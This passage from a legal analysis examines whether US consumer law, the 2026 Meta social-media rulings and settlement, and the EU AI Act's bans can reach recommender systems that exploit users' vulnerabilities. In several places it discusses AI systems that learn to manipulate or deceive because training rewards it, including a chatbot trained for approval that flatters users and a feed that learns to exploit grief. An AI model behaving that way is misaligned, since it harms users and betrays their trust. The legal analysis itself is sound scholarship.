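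Neither settlement is a precedent, but both show how a record of testing can strengthen the evidence. If a company compares two designs and one produces more unwanted purchases, the result is evidence that this design causes the injury. It is also evidence of knowledge if managers see the result and keep the design. An optimizer's logs might be equally good evidence of cause, but they would be much weaker evidence of knowledge if nobody read them.

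### Lost time, mental health and benefits

All of these cases involved money, whereas the midnight feed takes people's time and may damage their health. Coughenour counted time as part of the injury, and McKeown accepted the "time, trouble, aggravation, and money" that victims spent getting reimbursed, but those victims were trying to undo a financial loss. Neither decision establishes that three hours of watching videos is an injury in itself, and a court might well hesitate to call it one when the viewer chose to watch.

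Harm to mental health is less clearly covered. The FTC wrote in 1980 that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, such as when an advertisement offends some viewers' tastes. It left room for extreme cases where tangible injury is clearly demonstrated, citing as an analogy a law that bans debt collectors from making harassing late-night telephone calls. A claim about the midnight feed would therefore be stronger if it concerned sleep loss, self-harm or diagnosed illness rather than distress alone, because these are closer to the health risks the FTC already recognises.

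The agency made this kind of claim in a second case against Epic, alleging that the company acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers while matching them with strangers. The alleged harms included bullying, threats and exposure to traumatic subjects such as suicide. Epic settled that case too, so no court decided whether these harms were enough.

How a court weighs benefits may depend on how broadly it defines the practice. Personalised recommendation in general has large benefits, because most people like a feed that suits them, but using signs of distress to select distressing videos may have hardly any. The cases offer some support for both the broad and the narrow approach. Clark considered only Orkin's fee increase, which came with no better service, and not the value of pest control. McKeown accepted expert evidence about the Qchex website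 as a whole, but the expert compared it with banks that offered the same services more cheaply and securely. The narrower approach seems better suited to learned systems, because the court would ask what users would lose if the company removed the harmful part and kept the rest.

### Is the standard too open?

Businesses have long complained that they cannot tell in advance what is unfair. A speech published by the FTC (2003) acknowledged that in the 1970s the agency had misused its power by legislating against whatever it thought violated "public policy". This alarmed Congress, and the 1980 statement was partly a response to it. When Congress adopted the three-part test, it also allowed public policy to be used as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for that finding.

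The test is still very general. Clark admitted that it "does little to isolate the specific types of practices" that it covers. Corpay proposed a narrower rule, under which the FTC would also have to show that a practice violated a well-established policy in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. The Eleventh Circuit had written something similar in a 2018 case about the medical laboratory LabMD, but in *Corpay* the court rejected that passage as unnecessary to the earlier decision and contrary to the statute. Under Corpay's rule, the FTC might struggle to challenge an optimizer that chooses videos by signs of grief, because it would need to find an established legal policy against doing so.

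The objection has more force for remedies. In the LabMD case, the same court refused to enforce an order to maintain a reasonable data-security programme because the order was not specific enough. An order barring a platform from exploiting vulnerable users might fail for the same reason. The *Corpay* injunction, which the court upheld against the company, is a more promising model. It defines consent to a charge and excludes consent obtained through any interface that has the "substantial effect" of impairing a customer's ability to choose. That wording covers an interface that nobody designed to mislead. But agreeing to a fee is a fairly simple act, and an order about a feed would have to define something much less distinct.

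### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC now prefers to bring AI cases as deception rather than unfairness. To prove deceptive advertising, it must show that a company made a material representation that was likely to mislead reasonable customers. It need not prove intent or weigh benefits against injury. According to DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), recent cases have mostly concerned false claims about what AI products can do or how much money customers can earn with them.

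In December 2025 the FTC also set aside its earlier order against Rytr, a writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews, partly because the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use the tool illegally. This is consistent with *Neovi*, where the company had ample reason to know, but it suggests that the current FTC would want similar evidence before blaming a company for what others do with its software.

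On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about accuracy in AI systems. DiResta explains that, under the proposal, a company may deceive consumers if it distorts a system's outputs to serve an undisclosed objective. A company might do this by training a chatbot to win approval while marketing it as giving the best answers it can. An inaccurate answer is deceptive under the proposal only if it results from a design decision to put other objectives ahead of what users reasonably expect, or if the company misrepresented how likely errors are. Choosing approval as the training objective is arguably such a decision, even if nobody intended the flattery that results.

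The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (19 August 2026) comes closer to the working definition of exploitation. The practices it lists as raising concerns without adequate disclosure include a hotel charging more because it infers from data that a guest is travelling to a funeral, a ride service charging more to someone with a life-threatening medical emergency, and a shop charging a recent crime victim more for a security camera. In each case the price depends on a vulnerability, the seller expects to gain, and the customer pays more than under an ordinary price. Both FTC statements are proposals, not final policy. The pricing statement would not bind the FTC or anyone else, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of existing law in each case.

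The proposed solution to secret personalisation is disclosure, including the basis for the price and the types of data used. A company whose pricing system learned its own patterns may not know that basis, so it would have to investigate what the system responds to. This would remove some of the advantage of remaining ignorant. But disclosure does little for a person in an ambulance bay who cannot shop around. The FTC's reasoning was similar when it banned advertisements to cancer patients in 1975. The agency has left open whether some personalised prices are unfair even when customers know all about them.

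## What did American courts rely on in the cases over social media feeds?

States and private individuals, rather than the FTC, have brought the main American cases over what social media feeds do to young people. Three of them went to trial in 2026. A New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $942 million, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, and most of the states settled with Meta for up to $17.1 billion. In New Mexico, which produced the most detailed ruling, the state relied heavily on Meta's own research and on people who had worked there. This evidence clearly showed what Meta knew, but there was much less evidence that a feed had responded to anyone's weakness. One finding, about recommendations that linked children with predators, comes close to showing this.

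### A verdict about disclosure

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court split the trial into two phases. In February and March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act. In May, Biedscheid heard evidence without a jury on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. The court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which he issued on 6 August, covers both phases.

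The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, jurors had to determine how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used one if they had been. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024.

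This count measures how many teenagers lacked information, not how many a feed injured. A company could lose such a case over a purely chronological feed if it hid a known danger, and it might win one over an exploitative recommender that it had described honestly. The verdict therefore proves little about dependence, gain or harm. Meta said it would appeal, and its lawyers argued that the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful material, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026).

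### What Meta's researchers had written

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public, such as the right to clean air. Meta compared itself to a factory accused of pollution and argued that a court may stop the emissions but not demolish the building. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

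Much of the evidence about how Meta's products worked came from the company's own files. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". A May 2020 presentation drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies. "Teen Fundamentals", as it was titled, said that the part of the brain responsible for judgement and planning is still maturing in teenagers, and that their appetite for novelty and reward makes them very vulnerable. It also included a diagram linking fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.

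The files also included an August 2022 Meta presentation on late-night use, which reported that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use and 7.4% used it when most people would be sleeping. Meta's data showed that the heaviest 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. In June 2023, Meta researchers wrote that engagement played an especially large part in ranking posts for teenagers.

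Unlike the operator of the midnight feed, Meta had looked at at least some of what its system did to people at night, which is strong evidence of knowledge. The notification diagram is also some evidence of gain. But notifications and autoplay reach adults too, so these files don't show that the system behaved differently because a user was vulnerable. The remark about ranking is better evidence of that, since it suggests that the system treated teenagers differently from adults. Even so, engagement might count for more in teenagers' feeds for reasons unrelated to their weaknesses, and Biedscheid quoted only one sentence on the point.

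Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could have given its recommender other goals, for example by asking users more often what they value or by measuring value over longer periods. He had found that Meta commonly ran very short experiments. The same platform with a different objective could serve as a baseline, but nobody presented results from running such a version.

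### Finding 31: children recommended to predators

In finding 31, Biedscheid wrote that Meta's features recommend the accounts of vulnerable children to adult sexual predators, and predators' accounts to children, if the algorithms predict this will lead to engagement. The finding doesn't depend on what anyone at Meta wanted. A system that learns to offer people more of whatever they respond to will do so for predators as it does for other users.

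Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that its ranking had become more sophisticated at identifying people's interests and connecting them with matching content. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company who later consulted on well-being at Instagram, said that if a user's interest is little girls, "it will be really good at connecting you with little girls".

The next finding concerns Meta's own tests, which showed in June 2019 that users who followed minors' accounts would get recommendations for similar accounts and see photos of teenagers in Instagram's Explore section. The same internal document reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that the People You May Know feature was responsible for 80% of the adult-minor connections that broke Meta's rules.

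This is the best evidence of exploitation in the judgment. Childhood is a vulnerability, and resemblance to accounts that a predator already follows can serve as a proxy for it. The 2019 test indicates that recommendations depended on that resemblance. The gain in engagement has to be inferred from how the system works, because Biedscheid cited no measurement of it. Some of that engagement would come from the adult rather than the child, but under the working definition, the person harmed doesn't have to be the one who raises the objective.

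The judgment does not compare the 26% figure with the share of teenagers among recommendations to ordinary adults. If that share was also 26%, the system was not treating groomers differently, but if it was 5%, the system was responding strongly to their behaviour. The 80% figure comes from one employee's message and does not show how many of these adults would have found children by searching for them.

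The evidence on the amount of harm was even broader. A state expert estimated that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced sexual abuse involving technology of any kind in 2023. The state's own representative named Snapchat as the main platform for sextortion, in which someone threatens to expose a child's intimate images, usually for money. Biedscheid nevertheless concluded that recommended connections between adults and adolescents created the most significant risk of such crimes on Meta's platforms. He left WhatsApp out of his order partly because it doesn't recommend people or content.

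### How the judge dealt with causation

To show harm to mental health, the state relied on public health data, doctors, teachers and statistical experts. One of them, Zachary Ward, analysed a 2023 survey of adolescents in New Mexico. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He also estimated how much of each problem was due to social media, including 26% of cases of depressive symptoms and 15% of cases of sleeping less than eight hours. The 15% estimate means that 850 of every 1,000 teenagers who slept less than eight hours would have done so even without social media.

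Nobody can observe that second number directly. Ward adjusted for other influences that the survey had recorded, but unrecorded ones could still distort the result. A teenager who was already miserable might use social media more, as Kelly and Sharot's experiments on mood and browsing suggest. Ward also reviewed studies with stronger designs. The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies following adolescents over time, and experiments in which people cut down on social media, support a causal effect.

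Ward's baseline was a life without social media, so his figures cannot separate the effects of Instagram from those of TikTok, or of a personalised feed from a chronological one. To connect the harm to Meta, Biedscheid relied on Twenge's opinion that its platforms were a substantial contributor, and on doctors and school staff who named Instagram as a particular problem.

Meta called three experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, who said that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. A fourth expert, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. Biedscheid rejected the first three experts' approach as too restrictive and remarked that none of them regularly treats patients. He found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete. His explanation is brief and doesn't examine the disputed studies in detail, but a civil claimant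 doesn't need definitive proof. Biedscheid added that, even without Ward's percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were a highly probable result of features that quantify popularity and encourage use at all hours.

Meta also pointed to other causes, including other companies. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram. Biedscheid accepted that others shared responsibility but held that this was no defence. Under New Mexico law, conduct can be a cause if it is a significant link to the harm, even if it combines with something else. He considered Meta's market share only when he set the amount of money.

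He dealt with the teenagers' existing difficulties by analogy with the "eggshell plaintiff" rule. Under that rule, someone who injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the full injury, even if a healthier person would have suffered less. The claimant does not have to prove dependence, meaning that the defendant's conduct responded to their vulnerability, which is the hardest link to find in the evidence about feeds.

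### Two kinds of nuisance, one of which requires knowledge

New Mexico recognises public nuisance claims under both a statute and the older common law, which judges developed. The statute requires that the defendant acted "knowingly" and without lawful authority. The common-law claim requires only an unreasonable interference with a public right.

Biedscheid found that both kinds of nuisance existed. His main evidence that Meta knew about the dangers included the 2018 report and "Teen Fundamentals", and outside witnesses testified to the same effect. He didn't need to find that Meta wanted to hurt anyone, but he was not very precise about what it had to know. He wrote in one heading that Meta knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. Any company that trains a recommender on watch time knows that it is maximising watch time, but it may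 not know about a particular harmful pattern that the system has found.

This ambiguity may matter less on appeal than it seems, because the usual remedy for either kind of nuisance is abatement, which means stopping the harm and repairing the damage. If a higher court decided that the state had not proved knowledge, the common-law claim could still support the order.

That order requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but Biedscheid limited spending to five years because a longer plan would treat harms that do not yet exist. Meta must also hide like counts from minors by default, stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours, and limit their combined use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month. It may not recommend a minor's account to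 an adult who has no connection with the child.

These measures apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. In the state's separate case against Meta, a judge ordered the company in October 2026 to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

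### The Los Angeles verdict

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM or Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. In March 2026 a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

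Because the claim was for negligence, the first $3 million did not depend on proof that either company meant to harm her. For punitive damages, however, California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud in such a case, although conscious disregard for other people's safety can count as malice.

Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. This can show that a product was unsafe for her without showing that it had learned anything specific about her. The "substantial factor" test also allowed for her existing difficulties, much as Biedscheid's approach did for a whole state.

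Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and YouTube a new trial in early June, and each company filed a notice of appeal in July. No appeals court appears to have ruled on this case or the New Mexico one by early December 2026. The Los Angeles verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but another jury would not have to follow it.

### The states' trial and settlement

The largest case settled before it was decided. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, representing a larger group of states, went to trial against Meta in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. According to Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, the states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew the risks and hid them from the public. They also accused it of collecting data about children under 13 in breach of a federal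 privacy law.

The testimony again concerned the gap between what Meta knew and what it said in public. Béjar testified that internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company acknowledged. The states questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close Instagram. They accused him of promoting it publicly even though very few people used it.

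Meta had denied the allegations in court, and it settled in the second week without admitting them. The testimony may have helped bring about the settlement, but the parties had already been negotiating for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August after questioning lawyers about its details, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. The federal judgment covers fewer than 30 states, but the wider agreement resolves the claims of 51 attorneys general.

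The $17.1 billion is a maximum, payable over ten years. The privacy group EPIC explains that Meta will owe roughly 30% of it only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. California, for example, is guaranteed about $154 million a year, or $1.5 billion over the ten years, out of a maximum of nearly $2.2 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

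Meta also agreed to change its products for users under 18. By default, these users can spend no more than two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and can't use them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta will mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will review compliance. Most of the obligations last ten years, and only the participating governments and the courts can enforce them (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

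A settlement is a compromise in which neither side gets everything it wanted, as Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Its size may reflect the risk of losing, the cost of years of litigation or the value of ending dozens of cases at once, so it is not evidence that Meta's feeds exploited anyone. The product terms could still reduce exploitation even if nobody proves it. For example, a block after midnight stops a harmful night-time feed whether or not the feed has learned to recognise insomnia.

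### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two defences influenced what the claimants in these cases tried to prove. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute. It prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a teenager reads a cruel post on Instagram, she generally cannot sue Meta for publishing it.

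Claimants therefore sue over the platform's design. New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) says that the state framed its complaint this way to avoid Section 230. Biedscheid accepted the distinction, citing decisions from other courts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The danger came from the filter and Snapchat's system of rewards, not from anything another user had posted.

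A recommender is harder to separate from other people's posts, because without them it has nothing to recommend. Another appeals court still separated the two in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video about a "Blackout Challenge", and she died after attempting it. The court held that the algorithm's promotion of the video was TikTok's own expressive activity, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for what others express.

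That reasoning strengthens the second defence. If a recommendation is the platform's own expression, the First Amendment's protection of speech may limit what a court can do about it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It expressly left undecided the status of feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online, such as a feed that optimizes only for watch time. Meta has also sued California over its restrictions on personalised feeds, in the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025).

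In New Mexico, the two defences did not prevent liability, but they limited the remedy. Biedscheid sorted features by how closely they affect the presentation of content. He acted on notifications and like counts, which affect it least, and left autoplay, endless scrolling and recommended content alone. He thought the state's requests about algorithms were vague and would probably violate both laws. He also worried about damaging Meta while its competitors, which were not parties to the case, carried on as before. So although he found that content recommendations contribute to compulsive use, he ordered no change to how Meta ranks posts. His ban on recommending minors to unconnected adults restricts an algorithm, but it concerns accounts rather than posts and is easy to state.

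### Was it the ranking or the content?

These defences raise a question of fact as well as law. Suppose a 14-year-old hurts herself after seeing 30 videos about self-harm in one evening. The platform will argue that the videos caused the injury and that other people made them, while her lawyers will argue that the platform caused it by deciding to show her 30 of them.

Separating the effect of the ranking from the effect of the content requires keeping the available videos the same and changing only the ranking. If a chronological feed drawn from the same videos would have shown her three about self-harm instead of 30, the ranking accounts for the other 27. Evidence that 30 such videos do more harm than three would then show that the ranking made her worse off, even though it could not have harmed her without the videos. Comparing teenagers who use Instagram with teenagers who don't can't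 isolate the effect of the ranking, because the content and much else differ too.

The evidence in New Mexico was mostly of this broader kind. Biedscheid wrote that recommended content can create harmful feedback loops and draw users down a "rabbit hole", which is how the midnight feed works, but he gave this one sentence and cited no test or witness. A notification at 2 a.m. is easier to sue over because it can wake a child whatever it contains. As a result, these cases have produced the least evidence about the recommendation system, the part of a platform that learns the most about its users.

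### What would be left without the documents?

The $375 million verdict would be the hardest part of the New Mexico case to repeat against a company that had a feed as harmful as Meta's but no research on it. The state's Unfair Practices Act covers misleading statements that a business makes knowingly, and it allows civil penalties only for wilful violations. A company that never studied its feed might have made the same reassuring statements and believed them.

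The finding of statutory nuisance would also be weaker. It might still stand, because a company can learn of a risk from outside sources. In 2023 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesman, publicly warned that autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications and personalised recommendations can encourage excessive use by young people. After that, a large platform could hardly say that nobody had warned it. But a general warning would not prove that the company knew what its own system had learned to do.

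Without Meta's files, common-law nuisance would probably hold up best, because Ward's analysis, the doctors' testimony and the schools' experience came from elsewhere, and Biedscheid treated the injury to public health as sufficient on its own. Connecting that injury to one company would be harder without its usage data. The negligence finding in Los Angeles could also survive in principle, since a jury can ask what a careful company would have discovered. The punitive damages would be less likely to survive, because they require evidence of something worse than carelessness.

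Without the files, Finding 31 would lose its measurements as well as its proof of knowledge. Researchers outside Meta could repeat part of the 2019 test by creating accounts that follow minors and recording what Instagram recommends, but they could not reproduce the 26% figure because they would not know which accounts Meta had identified as groomers.

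## What must be shown under the EU AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation?

Unlike any of the American laws behind the cases over feeds, the EU's 2024 AI Act contains a ban that requires proof that a system responded to a person's weakness. That ban, Article 5(1)(b), prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities, but only those that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits systems that manipulate or deceive people. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Under either one, a regulator must prove significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, but does not have to prove that anyone meant to harm users or even to distort their behaviour.

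The two bans share most of their structure:

| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | Has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour |
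| Harm | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

In this table, "objective" has its legal meaning of an aim to distort behaviour, not the number that training raises.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that there must be a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the bans mean.

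Article 5(1)(b) is closer to the working definition of exploitation than any of the American laws, because it requires both dependence and harm, though not gain. Article 5(1)(a) does not require gain either, and it does not strictly require dependence, since a system that flashed hidden images at every user alike could violate it.

### Whose purpose makes a technique "purposefully manipulative"?

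The Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to distort behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers later extended the manipulation ban to systems that have this effect without being meant to. They also added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, which had covered only subliminal ones, and the final text calls the added techniques "purposefully" manipulative. These changes seem to conflict, because a system can distort behaviour by accident, but "purposefully" suggests that someone intended the manipulation.

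The European Commission resolves this by judging purpose by the technique itself rather than by anyone's state of mind. It counts techniques that someone designed to undermine free choice, and also techniques that "objectively aim" to do so. The ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". According to the guidelines, a system may learn to manipulate from training data that contains a lot of manipulation, for which they cite the paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues on characterising manipulation. It may also learn to manipulate because doing so earns good feedback from people. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to win approval fits this second case.

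Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took appropriate precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. The guidelines do not define "incidental", but their examples of deception suggest where the line might fall. A language model that sometimes makes up facts may be outside the ban if its provider warned users and added safeguards, while a system that learns to deceive because this improves its performance may be inside it. On this reading, a regulator would ask whether training rewarded the behaviour. Proof of gain is not a legal element, but it would then help show that the midnight pattern was more than incidental.

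A court might reject this reading. The Commission itself says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company could also argue that lawmakers wrote "purposefully" for a reason and that software has no purposes. The Commission's best reply is that the Act defines AI systems as pursuing explicit or implicit objectives, so the law already allows for aims that nobody programmed. It could add that the words about effects would achieve little if "purposefully" still required human intent. This second reply is weaker, because a designer might deliberately choose a manipulative technique without aiming at the particular change in behaviour that follows, and then both "purposefully" and the words about effects would still matter.

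### Foreseeable harm and outside causes

The AI Act's recitals explain its purpose but create no obligations of their own. Recital 28 justifies the bans by appeal to values such as dignity and equality. *Recital 29*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, states that the provider (the company that develops a system) and the deployer (the company that uses it) need not intend significant harm for the bans to apply, as long as the harm results from manipulative or exploitative practices. It also states that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that they could not control, including ones they could not reasonably foresee.

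The European Commission's guidelines apply a test close to negligence. The Commission considers it particularly relevant whether a provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable precautions, such as prior testing, user controls and following industry standards. In one example, the provider of a well-being chatbot wants people to live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise without rest or water. The system breaks the ban if someone could be expected to follow this advice and have a heart attack, and the provider has taken no suitable precautions.

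This standard is much easier for a regulator to meet than one requiring intent or knowledge, but it is not strict liability. It also gives companies a defence that Article 5 does not clearly support, since the article refers to harm that is "reasonably likely" but does not mention precautions.

The operator of the midnight feed would probably say that its users' troubles were outside factors. The guidelines give this some support, since they say a provider may be unable to foresee that a person will become depressed because of events in their private life. But the feed can exploit someone's grief without having caused it. Once the system selects videos by signs of grief, the grief is one of its inputs, and the distortion comes at least partly from how the system uses it.

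Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive patterns "predictably stem" from the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. If they are right, a company that trains its feed on watch time could not plausibly claim that patterns of this kind were unforeseeable, even if nobody predicted the particular one at issue.

### Loneliness, gambling and other gaps

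The exploitation ban is simpler on intent because it does not contain the word "purposefully", and the European Commission takes "exploitation" to mean objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. A regulator also does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that the people this ban protects already have a reduced ability to do so.

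The list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) is much more restrictive. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to include people's "known or predicted personality traits", which would have suited learned systems well, because a recommender mostly predicts how particular people will respond. The final text omits these traits, so a system that finds impulsive people and exploits their impulsiveness is covered only if the impulsiveness comes from something on the list.

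Age covers children under 18 as well as older people. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment. A social or economic situation can be temporary, as with unemployment or heavy debt, but it must be specific to a group. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it. The same reasoning would probably exclude grief and a run of sleepless nights. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still break the manipulation ban, but then the regulator must prove a prohibited technique and an impaired decision.

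Compulsive gambling is harder to classify, and the guidelines do not discuss it. A long-standing gambling disorder might count as a disability, because it is a recognised mental disorder and can seriously limit a person's life. A few months of reckless betting probably would not. A gambler deep in debt could qualify on economic grounds, but the ban requires the vulnerability to be "due to" that situation. A casino app that offers high-interest credit to people in debt exploits their debt. If it sends them free bets whenever they seem unable to stop, it exploits their compulsion, which may predate the debt. The ban might therefore protect a gambler only after he has already lost heavily.

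The guidelines' treatment of proxies leaves another gap. They give the example of an algorithm that advertises predatory loans in poor postcodes, using postcode as a proxy for financial desperation. They exclude targeting based on broad variables such as phone brand, city size or travel destinations, because these do not identify people in a specific economic situation. This may be right for each variable alone, but a learned system can combine hundreds of weak signals that together may identify people in debt better than a postcode would. A regulator should test how well the combination predicts the vulnerability instead of examining the inputs one at a time.

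State of mind still matters in a more limited way. According to the guidelines, a system that accidentally affects poor people more than others because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. But a company does exploit them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that significant harm is reasonably likely, and fails to correct it. A company that investigates such a system may therefore take on a liability that a competitor avoids by not investigating.

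### What the bans take from consumer law

"Material distortion" comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 EU consumer protection law. The directive defines it as appreciably impairing a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. The AI Act repeats most of this wording but extends it beyond commercial decisions.

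Under the directive, a practice only has to be likely to change the decision of an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A regulator does not have to find a consumer whose behaviour changed. The standard is the average member of a vulnerable group, rather than the average consumer, if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this. The group must be clearly identifiable and vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity.

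The average user is a poor test for a feed that treats every user differently. In the two-feed example, the typical user watched the ordinary feed and nothing happened to her. The European Commission recognises this problem and, although it would usually assess an average member of the targeted group, it would allow authorities to examine specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised.

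The Court of Justice held in *Compass Banca* (2024) that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. A company therefore cannot defend a manipulative design simply by saying that a sensible person would have seen through it. But the Italian case concerned a bank that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and the Court did not treat this as unfair in all circumstances. A regulator must still show why a particular practice is likely to distort decisions.

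Consumer law can be easier to enforce against visible design features. In May 2024, the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games €1.125 million over *Fortnite*. It objected to phrases such as "Get it now", which urged children to buy, and to countdown timers that misled them about how long items would remain available. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans direct appeals to children to buy things in all circumstances, so the authority did not have to measure how any child responded to those phrases. Epic disputed the decision. Although the case concerned children's vulnerability, it did not require evidence that *Fortnite* had learned to treat some children differently from others. This approach may be harder to apply to the midnight feed, which has no comparable visible feature.

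### The midnight feed, element by element

Suppose a regulator investigates the midnight feed and obtains its logs. The regulator can easily show that the feed is an AI system in use. The next step depends on which person it chooses as its example.

Suppose a regulator shows that a feed picks more distressing videos for a sleepless 40-year-old widow when she lingers on videos about loss, and that it stops doing so when it no longer receives this signal. This establishes that the feed's choices depend on the signal, but the exploitation ban does not apply because grief is not on its list of vulnerabilities. Losing her job could bring her case under the ban only if the feed exploited a vulnerability that came from her unemployment.

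Under the manipulation ban, the regulator has to show that the feed used a manipulative technique. The operator would reply that this is ordinary personalisation. The European Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when they rely on transparent algorithms, users' preferences and user controls, but a feed that responds to signs of distress without telling anyone does not fit that description. The operator might also argue that the user knew what the feed was doing. This would not necessarily defeat the claim, since Recital 29 also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The teenagers whom Winstone and colleagues interviewed described a similar loss of control.

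The regulator must next show distortion. If she watches for 90 minutes, and people like her watch an ordinary feed for 30, the extra hour is evidence that the system changed her behaviour. The same figures would show the operator's gain, but not that the feed impaired her ability to make an informed decision, because people also watch for longer when they are enjoying themselves. The regulator would need further evidence of that, such as repeated failed attempts to stop.

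The regulator is most likely to fail at proving significant harm. The European Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the people are. One bad night is unlikely to qualify, since short-term and reversible effects may count for less. Such effects can qualify if they recur often, and Recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time. The regulator would still have to separate the feed's effects on the user from those of her bereavement, which causes sleeplessness and low mood by itself. Harm that is reasonably likely is enough, so the regulator does not have to wait for her to become ill, but it needs some scientific basis for predicting the harm.

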